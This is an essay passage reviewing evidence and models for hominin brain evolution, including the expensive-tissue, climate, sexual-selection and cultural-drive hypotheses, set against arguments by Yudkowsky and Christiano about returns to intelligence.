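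Hominins could have found the energy for their brains in several ways. Meat contains more energy than leaves, cooking makes food easier to digest, and a body that takes in and uses more energy overall has more to spare for the brain.

In the earlier example of a pause in growth, an extra cm³ of brain increased offspring by 0.5% through better cognition and reduced them by 0.5% through its drawbacks. If meat then cuts the loss to 0.4%, β for brain size rises from zero to 0.001, and with a heritable variance of 1,000 the brain grows by 1 cm³ per generation. Growth stops when brains are large enough for the two effects to balance again. Reproduction never depends more on cognition than it did before the growth began. Someone who assumed a steady pressure would mistake the burst of growth for a sign that minds had suddenly become easier to improve.

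Leslie Aiello and Peter Wheeler proposed the best-known version of this idea, the expensive-tissue hypothesis, in 1995. The human gut uses a lot of energy and is smaller than expected for a primate of our size. They argued that better food allowed the gut to shrink and that the energy saved went to the brain. If such trade-offs are common, mammals with relatively large brains should have relatively small guts.

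Ana Navarrete, Carel van Schaik and Karin Isler tested this in 2011 with 100 species of mammals, including 23 primates. They compared organ sizes after subtracting body fat, which varies a lot between individuals. They found no tendency for larger-brained species to have smaller guts, though these species did tend to carry less fat. They proposed that hominins instead combined a more reliable food supply with savings on movement, growth and reproduction.

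The failed test counts against a general trade-off between gut and brain, but it does not rule out a trade-off in hominins. The idea also still seems viable for other animals. *Counter-gradient variation and the expensive tissue hypothesis explain parallel brain size reductions* (Nengovhela, Ivy and colleagues, 2023) uses it to help explain why some rodents have smaller brains at high elevation. The broader claim that species can evolve larger brains when more energy is available for them does not depend on the gut. Slower body growth could free some of that energy, for instance, which would fit human childhood. McElreath notes that the human brain stops growing by the age of ten, long before the body does, and that researchers have proposed that the brain's demands delay the body's growth.

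The dates make it hard to explain brain growth by cooking. *Quantum Leaps in Human Biocultural Evolution and the Relationship to Cranial Capacity* (Weber 2023) reports that some East African sites suggest hominins used fire when the opportunity arose 1.6 to 1.5 million years ago, but that signs of constant use appear only about 300,000 years ago. Weber's analysis of 193 skulls puts the start of rapid brain growth at about 2.1 million years ago. Most of the growth was over by the time signs of constant fire use appeared, so regular cooking can explain it only if it began more than a million years before it left clear traces. That is possible, because ash survives much less well than stone and, as Weber points out, the oldest surviving example of a practice is unlikely to date from its beginning.

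### Climate

A variable climate could have favoured hominins who could adapt their behaviour. *Different environmental variables predict body and brain size evolution in Homo*, by Will and colleagues, tested this and three other hypotheses with 166 *Homo* skulls from the last million years. They used a climate model to reconstruct the temperature, rainfall and plant productivity at each skull's site and date, and how much these had varied over 10,000 years.

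| Hypothesis | Where brains should be larger |
|---|---|
| Environmental stress | Cold, dry or unproductive places |
| Environmental constraints | Places with plenty of food |
| Environmental variability | Places where the climate changed a lot over thousands of years |
| Environmental consistency | Places where the climate stayed stable over thousands of years |

Will and colleagues divided the skulls into Neanderthals, *Homo sapiens* and other, mostly older *Homo*, and tested whether adding a climate variable improved predictions based on group alone. Plant productivity and long-term variation in rainfall were linked to brain size but explained little of its variation. Larger brains went with more stable conditions, which fits the consistency hypothesis and is the opposite of what one would expect if an unpredictable climate had selected for intelligence. Temperature explained an additional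 15–16% of the variation in body size, with larger bodies in colder places.

Before analysing the real skulls, Will and colleagues created 1,000 artificial datasets with known climate effects to see which ones their method could detect. For brain size, it could usually detect medium or strong effects of average conditions, such as annual temperature or the rainfall of the driest season, so the lack of a link with temperature is evidence against an effect of that size. The method usually missed effects of long-term variability, so instability could have mattered without being detected. Because the method had so little power to detect these effects, any it did find are also likely to be overestimated.

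Will and colleagues suggest that the consistency pattern arises because large brains need a reliable food supply. Populations with large brains could evolve in unstable places but would die out there more often. A food shortage would then select against brain tissue, even if the shortage also made intelligence more valuable. This would make climate pulses harder to interpret than the simple model above suggests, because the same drought could make a larger brain both more useful and harder to sustain.

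The study does not settle whether climate drove brain growth. It covers only the last million years, so it misses the first phase of rapid growth. Two analyses described in the previous section also disagree about whether climate mattered. González-Forero and Gómez-Robles caution that even where larger brains are found in a certain climate, hominins may have evolved them for other reasons and only then been able to live there.

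### Steady growth and a solved problem

If hominins had faced one unchanging food problem, the pressure would have weakened as they solved it. Steady improvement in cognition would then mean rising returns, which would strengthen Yudkowsky's case. But brain growth would also have slowed and stopped, whereas Püschel and colleagues found that brains grew faster within later species. Something must have kept renewing the pressure or making brain tissue easier to sustain.

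New foods, new regions and changes of climate could have done this, and they would have produced pulses. Gingerich's two phases of growth look like such pulses, but independent evidence for them is thin. The dates for fire do not match the phases closely, since its first signs appear near the end of the first phase and constant use appears about 400,000 years after the second began. Hominins ate more meat from roughly the time of *H. erectus*, which fits the first phase better, but the richer diet could just as easily have resulted from cleverer hunting as supplied the energy for larger brains.

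One consequence of the food hypotheses does favour Yudkowsky. Finding more food helps a hominin regardless of how much its rivals find, unless there is too little for everyone. In González-Forero and Gardner's best-fitting mixture, 90% of challenges are against nature. If that is even roughly right, reproductive success depended mostly on what hominins could do, and only a little on whether they outdid their rivals.

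## Mate choice and the sexual selection hypothesis

In *The Mating Mind* (2000), the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that the abilities to make jokes, sing and learn a vocabulary of 60,000 words grew because hominins preferred mates who had them. Hominins had no obvious need for these abilities if their large brains evolved to find food. Charles Darwin called this process of mate choice sexual selection. It can spread a trait that attracts mates even if the trait makes survival harder, as the peacock's tail does.

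In *Precis of 'The mating mind'*, Miller points out that several lineages tend to evolve the same efficient solution to a practical problem, whereas sexual ornaments are elaborate, require a lot of resources and are often unique to one species. He thinks the human brain looks more like an ornament. He claims to explain only the mental abilities that people display in courtship, such as language, art and humour.

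The sexual selection hypothesis must explain why hominins would have kept preferring clever mates. Biologists have proposed two main explanations, which imply different histories of selection pressure.

### A preference that feeds itself

In 1930 the geneticist Ronald Fisher suggested that a mating preference can spread because it leads to attractive sons. If most females like long tails, a female who picks a long-tailed male will have long-tailed sons, who attract many mates, and her daughters will inherit her taste. In the early 1980s, Russell Lande and Mark Kirkpatrick used mathematical models to confirm that this can work.

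Kirkpatrick's model has two genes, and a simplified version with invented numbers shows how a preference and a trait become linked. One gene makes men witty, and the other makes women choose only witty men. Half the population carries each gene, at first independently of the other. Women without the preference gene choose at random, so the witty half of the men father three quarters of the children. If each child takes each gene from one parent at random, 62.5% of the children carry the gene for wit. Of those, 55% also carry the preference gene, compared with 42% of the other children, because women with the preference gene had children only with witty men. If witty men also have more children in the next generation, the preference gene spreads too, although it does nothing for a woman's own survival or fertility.

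Lande treated both traits as matters of degree, so his model uses the multi-trait equation Δz = Gβ. Let w be men's average wit and p the level of wit at which women's preference and the drawbacks of wit balance. Suppose that the selection gradient on wit is β = 0.02 × (p − w) and that no selection acts on the preference itself. Each trait appears in only one sex, so each responds at half strength:

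Δw = ½ × V_A × β

Δp = ½ × B × β

V_A is the heritable variance of wit, here 1, and B is the genetic covariance between wit and preference. If B is 0.5 and chance raises the preference p one unit above wit w, wit at first grows by 0.01 per generation and the preference by 0.005. Wit catches up after gaining two units, and the selection pressure on wit, β, returns to zero. If B is 1.2, the preference at first grows by 0.012 per generation, so the gap widens by 0.2% per generation and β doubles about every 350 generations.

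This is runaway selection, which can start suddenly after a long period without change and then accelerate. The equations contain no limit, but in a real population growing drawbacks or a shortage of heritable variation would end it. Its direction depends on chance. If p had fallen below w, men would have become duller under the same equations. This role of chance could explain why other primates did not follow our path, and Miller has used this argument. In Times Higher Education's *Survival of the sexiest*, he suggests that a preference for novelty in our ancestors "just happened to be strong enough" to set off a runaway.

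### A display that reveals good genes

Miller favours a different explanation, in which clever people have better genes to pass on to their children. Everyone carries some slightly harmful mutations. Miller estimates that brain growth depends on about half of all genes, so many of these mutations could make a person a little less clever or amusing. Someone who chooses a witty partner would therefore tend to choose one with fewer harmful mutations.

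Suppose each harmful mutation lowers a child's chance of survival by 0.5%, and witty people carry ten fewer than average. Parents pass on about half of their mutations, so a witty partner's children have about five fewer and survive about 2.5% more often. Selection would favor the preference for wit because it leads to healthier children of both sexes, whereas Fisher's process requires only that females find the sons attractive.

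The display must also be hard to fake. The biologist Amotz Zahavi argued in 1975 that ornaments are reliable because they are burdensome, and a sick peacock cannot sustain a large tail. Miller counts art, music and humour among such ornaments. He thinks intelligence itself more likely reveals good genes directly, by showing how well the brain developed, and admits that his book did not make this distinction clear.

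Selection through such indicators could be steady. Miller cites an estimate of at least 1.6 new harmful mutations per person per generation over the last several million years, so people would always have differed in ways a display could reveal. But a steady preference does not produce steady brain growth. Part of the selection would only remove new mutations, which keeps minds from getting worse. The rest would enlarge the brain only until the drawbacks of a larger brain cancelled the benefit of attracting better mates. Living in a larger group would likewise enlarge it only up to a point.

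Miller also expects feedback between language and mate choice. Before language, people could judge a potential mate's mind only by behaviour, but conversation revealed knowledge, plans and humour. As people spoke better, they could choose mates more carefully, which favoured still better speakers. He thinks this loop was probably "the mainspring of human mental evolution", so even his indicator account implies that selection pressure for intelligence rose.

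### The missing sex difference

In 1993 Miller proposed runaway sexual selection in which females preferred creative males. He later abandoned this version because it predicts large sex differences. But after allowing for body size, men's brains are only about 100 cm³ larger than women's, and Miller reports no apparent sex difference in general intelligence, the common factor behind scores on different mental tests. According to book excerptise's reader's notes on *The Mating Mind*, he wrote that a runaway in males should have given men three-pound brains and left women with one-pound brains like those of other apes.

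This objection is good but not decisive, because men and women share most of their genes. Suppose selection acts only on men, and the genetic correlation between male and female brain size is 0.95. Women's brains would grow 95% as fast, so if men gained 900 cm³, women would gain 855. Lindenfors, Nunn and Barton (2007), in *Primate brain architecture and selection in relation to sex*, likewise expect that selection on one sex could either make the sexes differ or change both. Over 100,000 generations, however, the gap should have widened, because women would have had the drawbacks of a large brain without gaining mates. The small sex difference therefore fits a short runaway in males better than a long one.

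Miller replies that both sexes chose their mates. In his "fitness matching" model, everyone wants a partner with good genes, and people end up with partners of similar quality. This can work even under lifelong monogamy, where Fisher's runaway selection could not start. A witty person then gains a better partner instead of more partners.

For example, suppose half of each sex carries 90 harmful mutations and the other half carries 110. If people pair at random, half the couples are mixed, and their children average 100. If people instead pair with someone who has the same number, each couple's children average either 90 or 110, which doubles the variance between families. More children then have very few or very many mutations, so differences in survival remove harmful mutations faster. In the breeder's equation, this matching raises both heritable variation and selection pressure.

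Comparisons among primates also count against simple competition between males. Schillaci (2006), in *Sexual Selection and the Evolution of Brain Size in Primates*, found no significant link between relative brain size and relative testis size, a measure of how much the sperm of different males compete. Species in which males competed more for mates had relatively smaller brains, and the largest relative brains were associated with monogamy. This fits mutual choice, but it fits equally well with Dunbar's view that lasting pairs need clever partners. Schillaci's findings also don't rule out mate choice in other species. *Sexual selection impacts brain anatomy in frogs and toads* cites research on a wide range of animals suggesting that sexual selection might affect brain size.

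### Does intelligence attract?

If mate choice shaped the mind, people should prefer clever partners, and Miller thinks researchers can still observe that preference. Couples tend to resemble each other in intelligence, and Miller reports that they are more alike in vocabulary than in almost any other mental trait, as fitness matching predicts. But people often meet their partners at school or work, among others of similar ability, which could also explain the resemblance. Nor does resemblance show that clever couples have more surviving children, which selection for intelligence requires.

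People say they prefer more intelligent partners, but only up to a point. Gignac, Darbyshire and Ooi (2018), in *Some people are attracted sexually to intelligence*, asked 383 people to rate hypothetical partners at different levels of intelligence. On average, people preferred the 90th percentile, an IQ of about 120, to anything higher. *The costs of being exceptionally intelligent* (2020) repeated this with 236 members of the public and 220 students, and desirability again declined from the 90th to the 99th percentile. Of those who lowered their ratings, about 60% worried about compatibility and about 40% about social skills.

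Whether a preferred level below the maximum rules out runaway selection depends on whether people had in mind a percentile, which is a rank within the population, or a fixed level of intelligence. If they want someone cleverer than nine in ten of those around them, the preferred level rises with the average, and selection continues indefinitely. If they want an IQ of 120 by today's standard, selection weakens as the population approaches it. The surveys cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

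These studies do offer a rough test of Fisher's process, which requires the genes for intelligence to be correlated with the genes for a preference for it. Gignac and colleagues used a questionnaire on how far intelligence attracts people sexually, and scores on it had almost no correlation (−0.02) with the person's own tested intelligence. More intelligent people did rate partners of average or lower intelligence as less desirable (a correlation of about −0.25), and in the 2020 samples they gave higher ratings to partners at the 90th percentile, but they may simply prefer partners like themselves. The correlation between test scores and survey answers is also a poor proxy for the genetic covariance B.

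Hypothetical partners may be a poor guide to real attraction, so Driebe, Sidari and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligence can be detected but is not found attractive*, had women rate real men. They gave 88 men eight intelligence tests, then photographed them and filmed them reading vowels, reading difficult newspaper headlines and trying to make an experimenter laugh within 30 seconds. The men were rated by 179 women, with separate groups judging intelligence, funniness, looks and appeal as a mate.

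The women could partly detect intelligence: their average rating of each man's intelligence correlated 0.34 with his test results. But after controlling for looks, more intelligent men were slightly less appealing as mates. Watching the men read headlines or tell a joke did not raise the appeal of the more intelligent men any more than that of the others. Men the women found funny were more appealing, but measured intelligence did not predict who seemed funny.

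In a second experiment, 763 psychology students went on three-minute speed dates and took a test of vocabulary, which Miller treats as a courtship display. On a seven-point scale, appeal rose by 0.30 for each point of perceived intelligence and by 0.41 for each point of perceived funniness. The effect of the vocabulary score on appeal was −0.01 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04).

The speed dates are weaker evidence against Miller than they seem, because each extra unit of vocabulary score raised a student's perceived intelligence by only 0.08. If the coefficients are on the same scale, and vocabulary makes people attractive only by making them seem intelligent, its expected effect on appeal is 0.08 × 0.30, or about 0.02, which lies inside the interval. The videos are a better test because the women judged intelligence more accurately, although they found most of the men unappealing.

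Langmann, Hofer and colleagues (2021), in *What you see is what you want to get*, found much the same in 2,188 ratings from speed dates among 87 women and 88 men. They measured three kinds of intelligence, two kinds of emotional competence, and creativity. Only women's creativity predicted appeal, and with six abilities tested in each sex, that one result could easily be chance.

All of these meetings were short. Miller estimates that a hominin would have spoken about a million words to a partner before conceiving a child. At his rate of three words a second, a three-minute date allows each person fewer than 300. Driebe and colleagues answer that a partner for a brief affair contributes only genes, and that people can detect intelligence at once, so if it had evolved to advertise good genes, it should attract people immediately. They suggest that people value it later, in long relationships,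 because clever partners earn more and stay healthier. Gignac and colleagues' survey gives this a little support. Between the 25th and 75th percentiles, higher intelligence raised people's interest in a long-term partner more than it raised sexual attraction.

*A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, with 10,358 people in 43 countries, found that people judge partners more favourably when the partners match their stated ideals. Hominins may well have preferred clever long-term partners. The experiments mainly weaken the claim that they did so because cleverness revealed good genes.

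### When mate choice could have acted

The surveys and experiments can't be used to date the selection pressure because they only cover living people. A strong preference today could be ten thousand or two million years old, and a weak one could be left over from a stronger preference. The small sex difference reflects what happened in the past, but we can't tell from it when that happened. Miller makes very few claims about dates.

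He once cited the speed of brain growth as a reason to suspect runaway sexual selection, since the brain tripled in "just two million years". But the skulls imply that selection was very weak on average, so a runaway isn't needed to explain that pace. A single runaway would probably have ended within a small part of that time. Several runaways, each started by chance, could have produced pulses of growth. If mate choice became powerful only with fully modern language, which may date from around 100,000 years ago, it came too late to explain most of the growth in brain volume. It could still have improved minds after that without enlarging brains.

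In runaway sexual selection, the advantage comes only from outdoing rivals, and Yudkowsky concedes that such selection can inflate the fitness value of small cognitive gains. In the indicator account, outdoing rivals still decides who gets the best partner, but having fewer harmful mutations is useful in itself.

Miller adds that courtship might favour people who invent attractive fantasies over people with an accurate picture of the world. He compares human ideologies to the eye-spots on a peacock's tail, which catch attention because they resemble eyes, though not very closely.

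## Learning from others and the cultural drive hypothesis

The cultural drive hypothesis holds that large brains spread among hominins because they made it easier to learn from other people. The biochemist Allan Wilson, who introduced the term in the 1980s, proposed that clever animals invent useful behaviours more often and pass them on more reliably, and that each new tradition changes the conditions the species must adapt to. The biologist Kevin Laland and the anthropologist Joseph Henrich later developed the idea into an explanation of the human brain.

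The cultural drive hypothesis proposes a feedback loop. Useful skills spread by copying, so individuals who copy well learn more of them and leave more children. A population of better copiers loses fewer skills and keeps more new ones. The next generation then has more to learn, which increases the advantage of a brain that learns well.

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop can change selection pressure. Suppose each skill a person learns brings 1% more offspring. Each extra cm³ of brain lets that person learn another 0.5% of the skills in circulation, but its drawbacks reduce offspring by 0.1%. In a group with 10 skills, the extra cm³ brings 0.05 skills, worth 0.05% more offspring, so selection favours smaller brains. With 20 skills, the benefit and the drawbacks cancel out. With 60, the benefit is 0.3%, a net gain of 0.2%, so the selection gradient β is 0.002 per cm³. Selection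 has gone from negative to strongly positive with no change in food, climate or rivals.

The skills could be ways of finding food, deceiving rivals or courting mates, so the hypothesis is compatible with most other explanations of brain growth. This also makes it hard to test, since almost any increase in skill would fit it. Its distinctive claim is that selection on brains depended on how much there was to copy.

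### Skills that compete for memory

Markov and Markov built a simulation, TribeSim, to find out whether the loop works and where it ends. Individuals live in groups that hunt for a fixed total of 3,000 units of food a year. They can learn hunting skills, which increase the group's catch, tricks, which increase an individual's share of it, and useless skills, which only waste food.

Everyone starts with no memory for skills, and a single gene controls how much memory a person has. Brain volume is 20 plus the size of the memory, and parents need food equal to twice a child's brain volume to produce the child. An average skill takes up one unit of memory, so a child with room for ten average skills needs 60 units of food, compared with 40 for a child with no memory. Each year, everyone tries to learn one skill from a random member of the group and to teach one to another. An attempt fails if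 the skill doesn't fit in the learner's free memory. People have a 2% chance per year of forgetting each skill, and they occasionally invent a new one.

In the simplest version, the population is one group of about 450 to 500 people, and only tricks and useless skills exist. At first, memory is a slight disadvantage because there is nothing to remember, but mutation keeps average memory at about 0.3 units. Eventually someone with enough memory invents a trick that is small and effective. Others can gain from copying it, so selection starts to favour memory. More memory preserves more tricks, and anyone who cannot learn them gets less food.

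Brains then grow quickly until extra memory is no longer worth the food it requires. Each extra unit needs the same amount of food, but a larger memory takes longer to fill, so people benefit from the last unit only late in life. This limit does not depend on how difficult it is to build a better brain.

After that, brains shrink. Small skills spread more easily than large ones because they fit into the memories of people with little room left. The average remembered skill still gets larger for about 15,000 years, since larger skills tend to be more effective and growing memories can hold them, but then small skills take over. People learn skills one at a time, so they die before they can fill a large memory with small ones, and selection favours less memory. Markov and Markov call this the "vicious circle of meme simplification", where a meme is a skill that spreads by copying. People still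 become more effective tricksters while their brains shrink, because the surviving skills are more effective for their size.

Over the 70,000 simulated years, the net selection pressure on brain size starts slightly negative, becomes strongly positive, falls to zero and turns negative again.

In a version with only hunting skills, the runaway does not start without competition between groups, because large memories are a disadvantage to the people who have them, while everyone shares the extra food. When groups of at most 15 compete, hunting skills lead to larger brains than tricks do in the simplest version. If both hunting skills and tricks can spread, the runaway starts at every level of competition. Doubling the average lifespan, from about 27 to 52 years, raises the number of skills a person knows from 16 or 17 to 36 or 37 and makes the runaway much stronger. Tripling the population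 also leads to larger brains, but tripling the rate of invention makes them slightly smaller, so the loop depends more on people who can preserve skills than on people who can invent them.

Markov and Markov also let the ability to learn evolve in their model, and assumed that a perfect learner's brain was 30 units larger. This ability helps equally with simple and complicated skills, so it does not favour simple ones. In the most favourable versions of the model, it rose to about 0.9 of its maximum, which added 27 units to a brain that had started at 20. Markov and Markov think language is this kind of ability, since it takes a lot of brain tissue but makes even complicated things easier to teach.

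The simulation shows that the loop can work, but it does not reconstruct human evolution. Markov and Markov chose a high mutation rate and strong effects of skills so that evolution would finish within 70,000 years. Simulated individuals cannot improve an existing skill, which is probably why their culture develops more and more slowly, whereas human technology developed faster and faster.

Almost all the benefit of intelligence in TribeSim is also positional. Tricks only move food from one person to another. Everyone is born with a hunting efficiency of 10, so 300 untrained hunters already take the entire yearly food supply. Once the whole supply is being taken, a group that hunts better gains only what other groups lose.

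### Learning alone or by copying

In *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (2018), Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues simulated a world in which knowledge can increase the total number of people. They also let people learn alone, by trial and error. The simulation began with 50 groups of ten, in which everyone had a tiny brain and learned alone. It ran for 200,000 generations, or five to six million years.

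In this model, a brain can hold only as much knowledge as its size allows. Learning alone fills a certain fraction of the brain on average. Copying transfers a certain fraction of what the other person knows, which Muthukrishna and colleagues call transmission fidelity. Children first learn alone or from a parent. Later they can learn alone again or copy another adult, and genes influence how strongly they prefer to copy the most knowledgeable adults.

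Copying can increase the benefit of a larger brain or remove it. Suppose that a child learning alone fills half its brain, while a child who copies can acquire up to 90% of what adults know. If adults know 30 units, up to 27 can be copied. A child with a brain of size 20 learns 10 units alone or 20 by copying, and each extra unit of brain adds one unit of copied knowledge, compared with half a unit for a child learning alone. A child with a brain of size 40 learns 20 units alone or 27 by copying. Those 27 units already fit, so a larger brain would not help the copier. Selection therefore favours larger brains among copiers only while there is more to copy than their brains can hold.

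How much a population knows depends on how accurately people copy. If each generation keeps 90% of the previous generation's knowledge, 30 units shrink to about 20 in four generations, which is what the child with a brain of 40 could have learned alone. Knowledge accumulates only if some learners happen to surpass the person they copied, and the next generation copies those learners.

A larger brain also raises the risk of dying before reproduction. That risk is

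d = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where b is brain size, a is knowledge and λ measures how much knowledge helps survival. An empty brain of size 50 carries a risk of 25%. If λ is 1, filling the brain cuts the risk to 9%, and if λ is 2, to 3%. But with λ at 1, a full brain of size 60 carries a risk of 13%, so survival alone never favours a larger brain. Larger brains spread because people who know more than their group's average have more children, and because groups with more knowledge can support more members.

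Most simulated species continued to learn mainly alone. To identify cumulative culture, Muthukrishna and colleagues looked for species whose average knowledge was so great that a typical individual would have had less than a 0.1% chance of acquiring it alone. Four conditions made this outcome more likely:

- People copy very accurately. Fidelity had to be nearly 100% if everyone started by learning alone, or above about 85% if everyone started by copying.
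- Their ancestors were already good at learning alone, which gave copiers something worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless.
- Knowledge greatly improves survival.
- More knowledgeable people have slightly more children than others, but not many more.

The last condition conflicts with the simulation by Gavrilets and Vose, where larger mating rewards brought on the explosion sooner. In the model of Muthukrishna and colleagues, cumulative culture was most common when someone who knew 10 units more than average had about 5% more children, and much rarer when the advantage was 24%. Strong competition favoured lineages that quickly evolved larger brains through individual learning, and the population lost the variation from which copying could have evolved. Many such populations died out. If this is right, the shift towards stable pairs that Flinn and colleagues infer for *Homo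 erectus* would have helped cultural drive.

The exact thresholds matter less than the conditions. Muthukrishna and colleagues say they "stacked the deck" against copying, because a child who chooses to copy may miss the second round of learning. They also held copying fidelity fixed within each run, although a theory of human evolution should also explain the ability to copy accurately. They suspect that fidelity would have increased if they had let it evolve.

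The conditions could explain why chimpanzees did not evolve in the same way. When nobody knows much, copying others is worse than learning alone, so a species may never reach the point where copying is better. Ngo considered a similar explanation for why other animals lack language. A species that never starts the process would stay far behind humans even if each later step was harder than the last. This is another reason to doubt Yudkowsky's inference from the gap between humans and other species.

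In species where brain growth does take off, selection pressure rises and then levels off. Individual learning first enlarges the brain. The accumulated knowledge then makes copying others worthwhile, and copying makes still larger brains valuable. Growth eventually stops because the risk of dying rises with the square of brain size.

### When tools became too complicated to invent alone

Archaeologists can look for the start of cumulative culture in stone tools. In *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, Paige and Perreault (2024) counted the steps needed to make them. A 2.6-million-year-old sharpened flake from Ethiopia took three steps, and a blade made in Finland about 10,000 years ago took 19. According to ScienceAlert's *A critical boom in technology traced back*, Paige and Perreault compared 62 sequences of steps from 57 sites.

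To find out how complicated a tool can get without cumulative culture, they also looked at tools made by chimpanzees and other animals, tools made by inexperienced people, and the results of striking stones at random (IFLScience, *When did our ancient ancestors start to build on the knowledge*). These took between one and six steps. The table lists the ancient tools alongside the phases of brain growth that Gingerich found.

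| Years ago | Steps per stone tool | Brain size |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million | 2 to 4 | Stable until 2.0 million, then growing |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 | Growing until 1.5 million, then stable until 700,000 |
| Since 600,000 | 5 to 18 | Growing until 10,000 |

Paige and Perreault conclude that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago. Reports differ by about one step on the highest and lowest counts. Scientific American describes a Finnish blade that took more steps to make than the maximum of 18 given by other outlets, but this does not affect the date.

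Other evidence puts the change in the same broad period. ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) lists hearths, regular control of fire and stone blades fixed to handles, all from the Middle Pleistocene. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* dates the earliest evidence of cumulative culture to the same period, roughly 750,000 to 125,000 years ago. It cites experiments suggesting that people would find many tools from this period difficult or impossible to master alone or just by watching.

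This date is probably the latest that cumulative culture could have begun. The inexperienced toolmakers in the comparison were modern people, whose brains are much larger than those of *Homo erectus*. If *H. erectus* could devise only four or five steps alone, some of its six- and seven-step tools already required cumulative culture. Stone tools also preserve only a small part of what people know. The review *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* (Key, 2026) dates barbed bone points to 800,000 years ago and a planned method of making large flakes in southern Africa to about 900,000 years ago.

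The sample is small, and having more tools from the latest period would by itself tend to widen the range. But it would not raise the minimum, which rose from two steps to four and then five. Tools therefore did become more complicated, though the timing of the jump is uncertain.

### What drove the earlier growth

A start for cumulative culture around 600,000 years ago fits the last phase of brain growth well, since the two began about 100,000 years apart and their dates are uncertain by more than that. Brains and culture grew together, as we would expect if they reinforced each other. But larger brains might also have grown for some other reason and then made longer recipes possible.

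The same date is much too late to explain the earlier growth. Brains had already doubled in size by about a million years ago, which is about 63% of the increase up to today on a logarithmic scale. Paul Christiano argues that hominins advanced rapidly once selection turned to accumulating culture. His argument would therefore fit only the last part of the record, unless the relevant kind of selection began long before the earliest evidence of it from stone tools.

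In the TribeSim model, skills can drive brain growth even if nobody improves on them, as long as copying them is easier than reinventing them. Key argues on similar grounds that genes and culture were influencing each other well before two million years ago. He dates the oldest known flaked tools to 3.3 million years ago and estimates statistically that hominins began making such tools about 3.9 million years ago. In experiments he cites, people learned to make stone tools more easily when someone taught them, especially with words. Individuals who were better at learning or teaching could therefore have benefited from the start.

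Key, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, examined the dates of African sites with Oldowan tools, which are simple flakes struck from a stone core. They found no gap long enough to suggest that early hominins had ever lost the technique. This is consistent with hominins learning toolmaking from one another without interruption. But the tools are simple enough for people to devise alone, so hominins who kept reinventing them could have left the same record.

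Tools could also have led to larger brains by helping to supply the energy they need. Key revises Aiello and Wheeler's expensive-tissue hypothesis to include learned ways of finding food in a feedback loop. Better techniques provide richer food, the extra energy supports a larger brain, and a larger brain can learn better techniques. The appearance of handaxes about 1.8 million years ago, early in the first phase of brain growth, is consistent with this. However, the skulls would look the same if the richer diet had another cause.

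The long pause in brain growth that followed is hard to explain with a self-sustaining loop. The number of steps does not seem to have increased much during the pause either, which suggests that the two were connected. But in both simulations, once a runaway has started, it continues until large brains become too much of a burden. For growth to start again, something must have changed around 700,000 years ago. More accurate copying, perhaps through better language, would be enough in both models, but there is no direct evidence of when copying improved.

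Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that competition between individuals, life in large groups or learning without others may have enlarged hominin brains before cumulative culture began. In their theory, cumulative culture could take off only if our ancestors were already clever, so the theory relies on some other cause for the earlier growth.

### Copying or outwitting

The cultural and Machiavellian hypotheses both predict that people should be good at working out what others think, but they differ on what this ability is mainly for. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* reports an experiment that compared the two uses in 280 children in Vancouver, aged three to seven.

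Each child first watched two adults play three rounds of a game. One adult, the proposer, divided four stickers between two baskets, and the other, the responder, chose a basket. The child then took the proposer's place for four rounds against the same responder. Some children had seen the proposer split the stickers evenly. Others had seen the stickers split three and one, with either a selfish responder who always took the three or a nice one who always took the one. In a control group, a box hid the division and the choice.

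To get the most stickers, a child should split them evenly with the selfish responder, which earns two instead of one, and unevenly with the nice responder, which earns three instead of two. A child who copies would do what the adult did with either responder. In the first round, 62% of the control group split the stickers evenly, compared with 91% of the children who had seen an even split. Only 28% of those who had seen an uneven split did so, whether the responder was selfish or nice. With the selfish responder, these children therefore got at most about 1.3 stickers on average instead of two. They changed their behaviour only slightly over the four rounds.

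The researchers also tested how well the children understood other people's thoughts. Before dividing the stickers, the adult had performed several pointless actions, such as tapping each one twice. Children who understood others better copied fewer of these actions, as one would expect if understanding others helps people learn selectively. They were not clearly better at getting stickers.

The result only modestly favours the cultural hypothesis. The demonstration was presented as a way of learning the game, so the children had reason to treat it as instructions, and copying an adult is sensible when the rules are new. The stakes were also low, since the children were only dividing stickers. People may also learn a society's rules first and use them against others later. The researchers considered this possibility and found that older children were even more likely to copy an uneven split,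 but the oldest children tested were not yet seven. The experiment also doesn't show when either ability evolved.

Comparisons among primates also give limited support. Muthukrishna and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.69 between a primate species' brain size and how often researchers have seen its members copy one another. After correcting for shared ancestry, the correlation falls to 0.36, so copying accounts for about 13% of the variation instead of 48%. Their simulation gave a correlation of 0.72 for species that learn mostly by copying.

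That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. To imitate the primate data, Muthukrishna and colleagues multiplied each simulated species' tendency to copy by its group size, because observers see more copying in larger groups. Among species that mostly copy, the resulting measure has a correlation of 0.98 with group size. Its correlation with brain size is therefore almost the same as the correlation between group size and brain size, which is also 0.72 and which Dunbar's hypothesis predicts too.

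A more distinctive prediction is that the link between brain size and group size should be weaker in animals that mostly learn alone. In the simulation, the correlation for such species was 0.42. That would explain why the link is missing in hoofed animals and carnivores, which copy less than primates do.

### Knowledge that no single brain has to hold

Culture can also reduce the pressure for intelligence. Someone who can copy a good spear does not need to be clever enough to invent one. In the TribeSim simulation, the average person eventually knows only about 4% of the skills in the population, and people become more effective while their brains shrink. In the model of Muthukrishna and colleagues, a copier whose brain can already hold everything worth copying gains nothing from a larger brain.

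Muthukrishna and colleagues speculate that this effect may have started the process. When East African forests gave way to savannah, food became harder to obtain, which made large brains harder to sustain. Copying would have been a less demanding way to acquire knowledge than working things out alone, so a shortage that favoured smaller brains could have pushed hominins towards copying. The researchers have not tested this idea in their model.

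Once brains reach a biological limit, such as the difficulty of giving birth to babies with larger heads, knowledge can still grow if people specialise, spend longer learning or teach more accurately. These changes require continued access to knowledge. Muthukrishna and colleagues point out that a species that depends on copying would evolve smaller brains if it copied less accurately or lost what it knew. Human brains did shrink slightly in the last 10,000 years, but we cannot tell from this which of these effects was responsible, or whether culture was involved.

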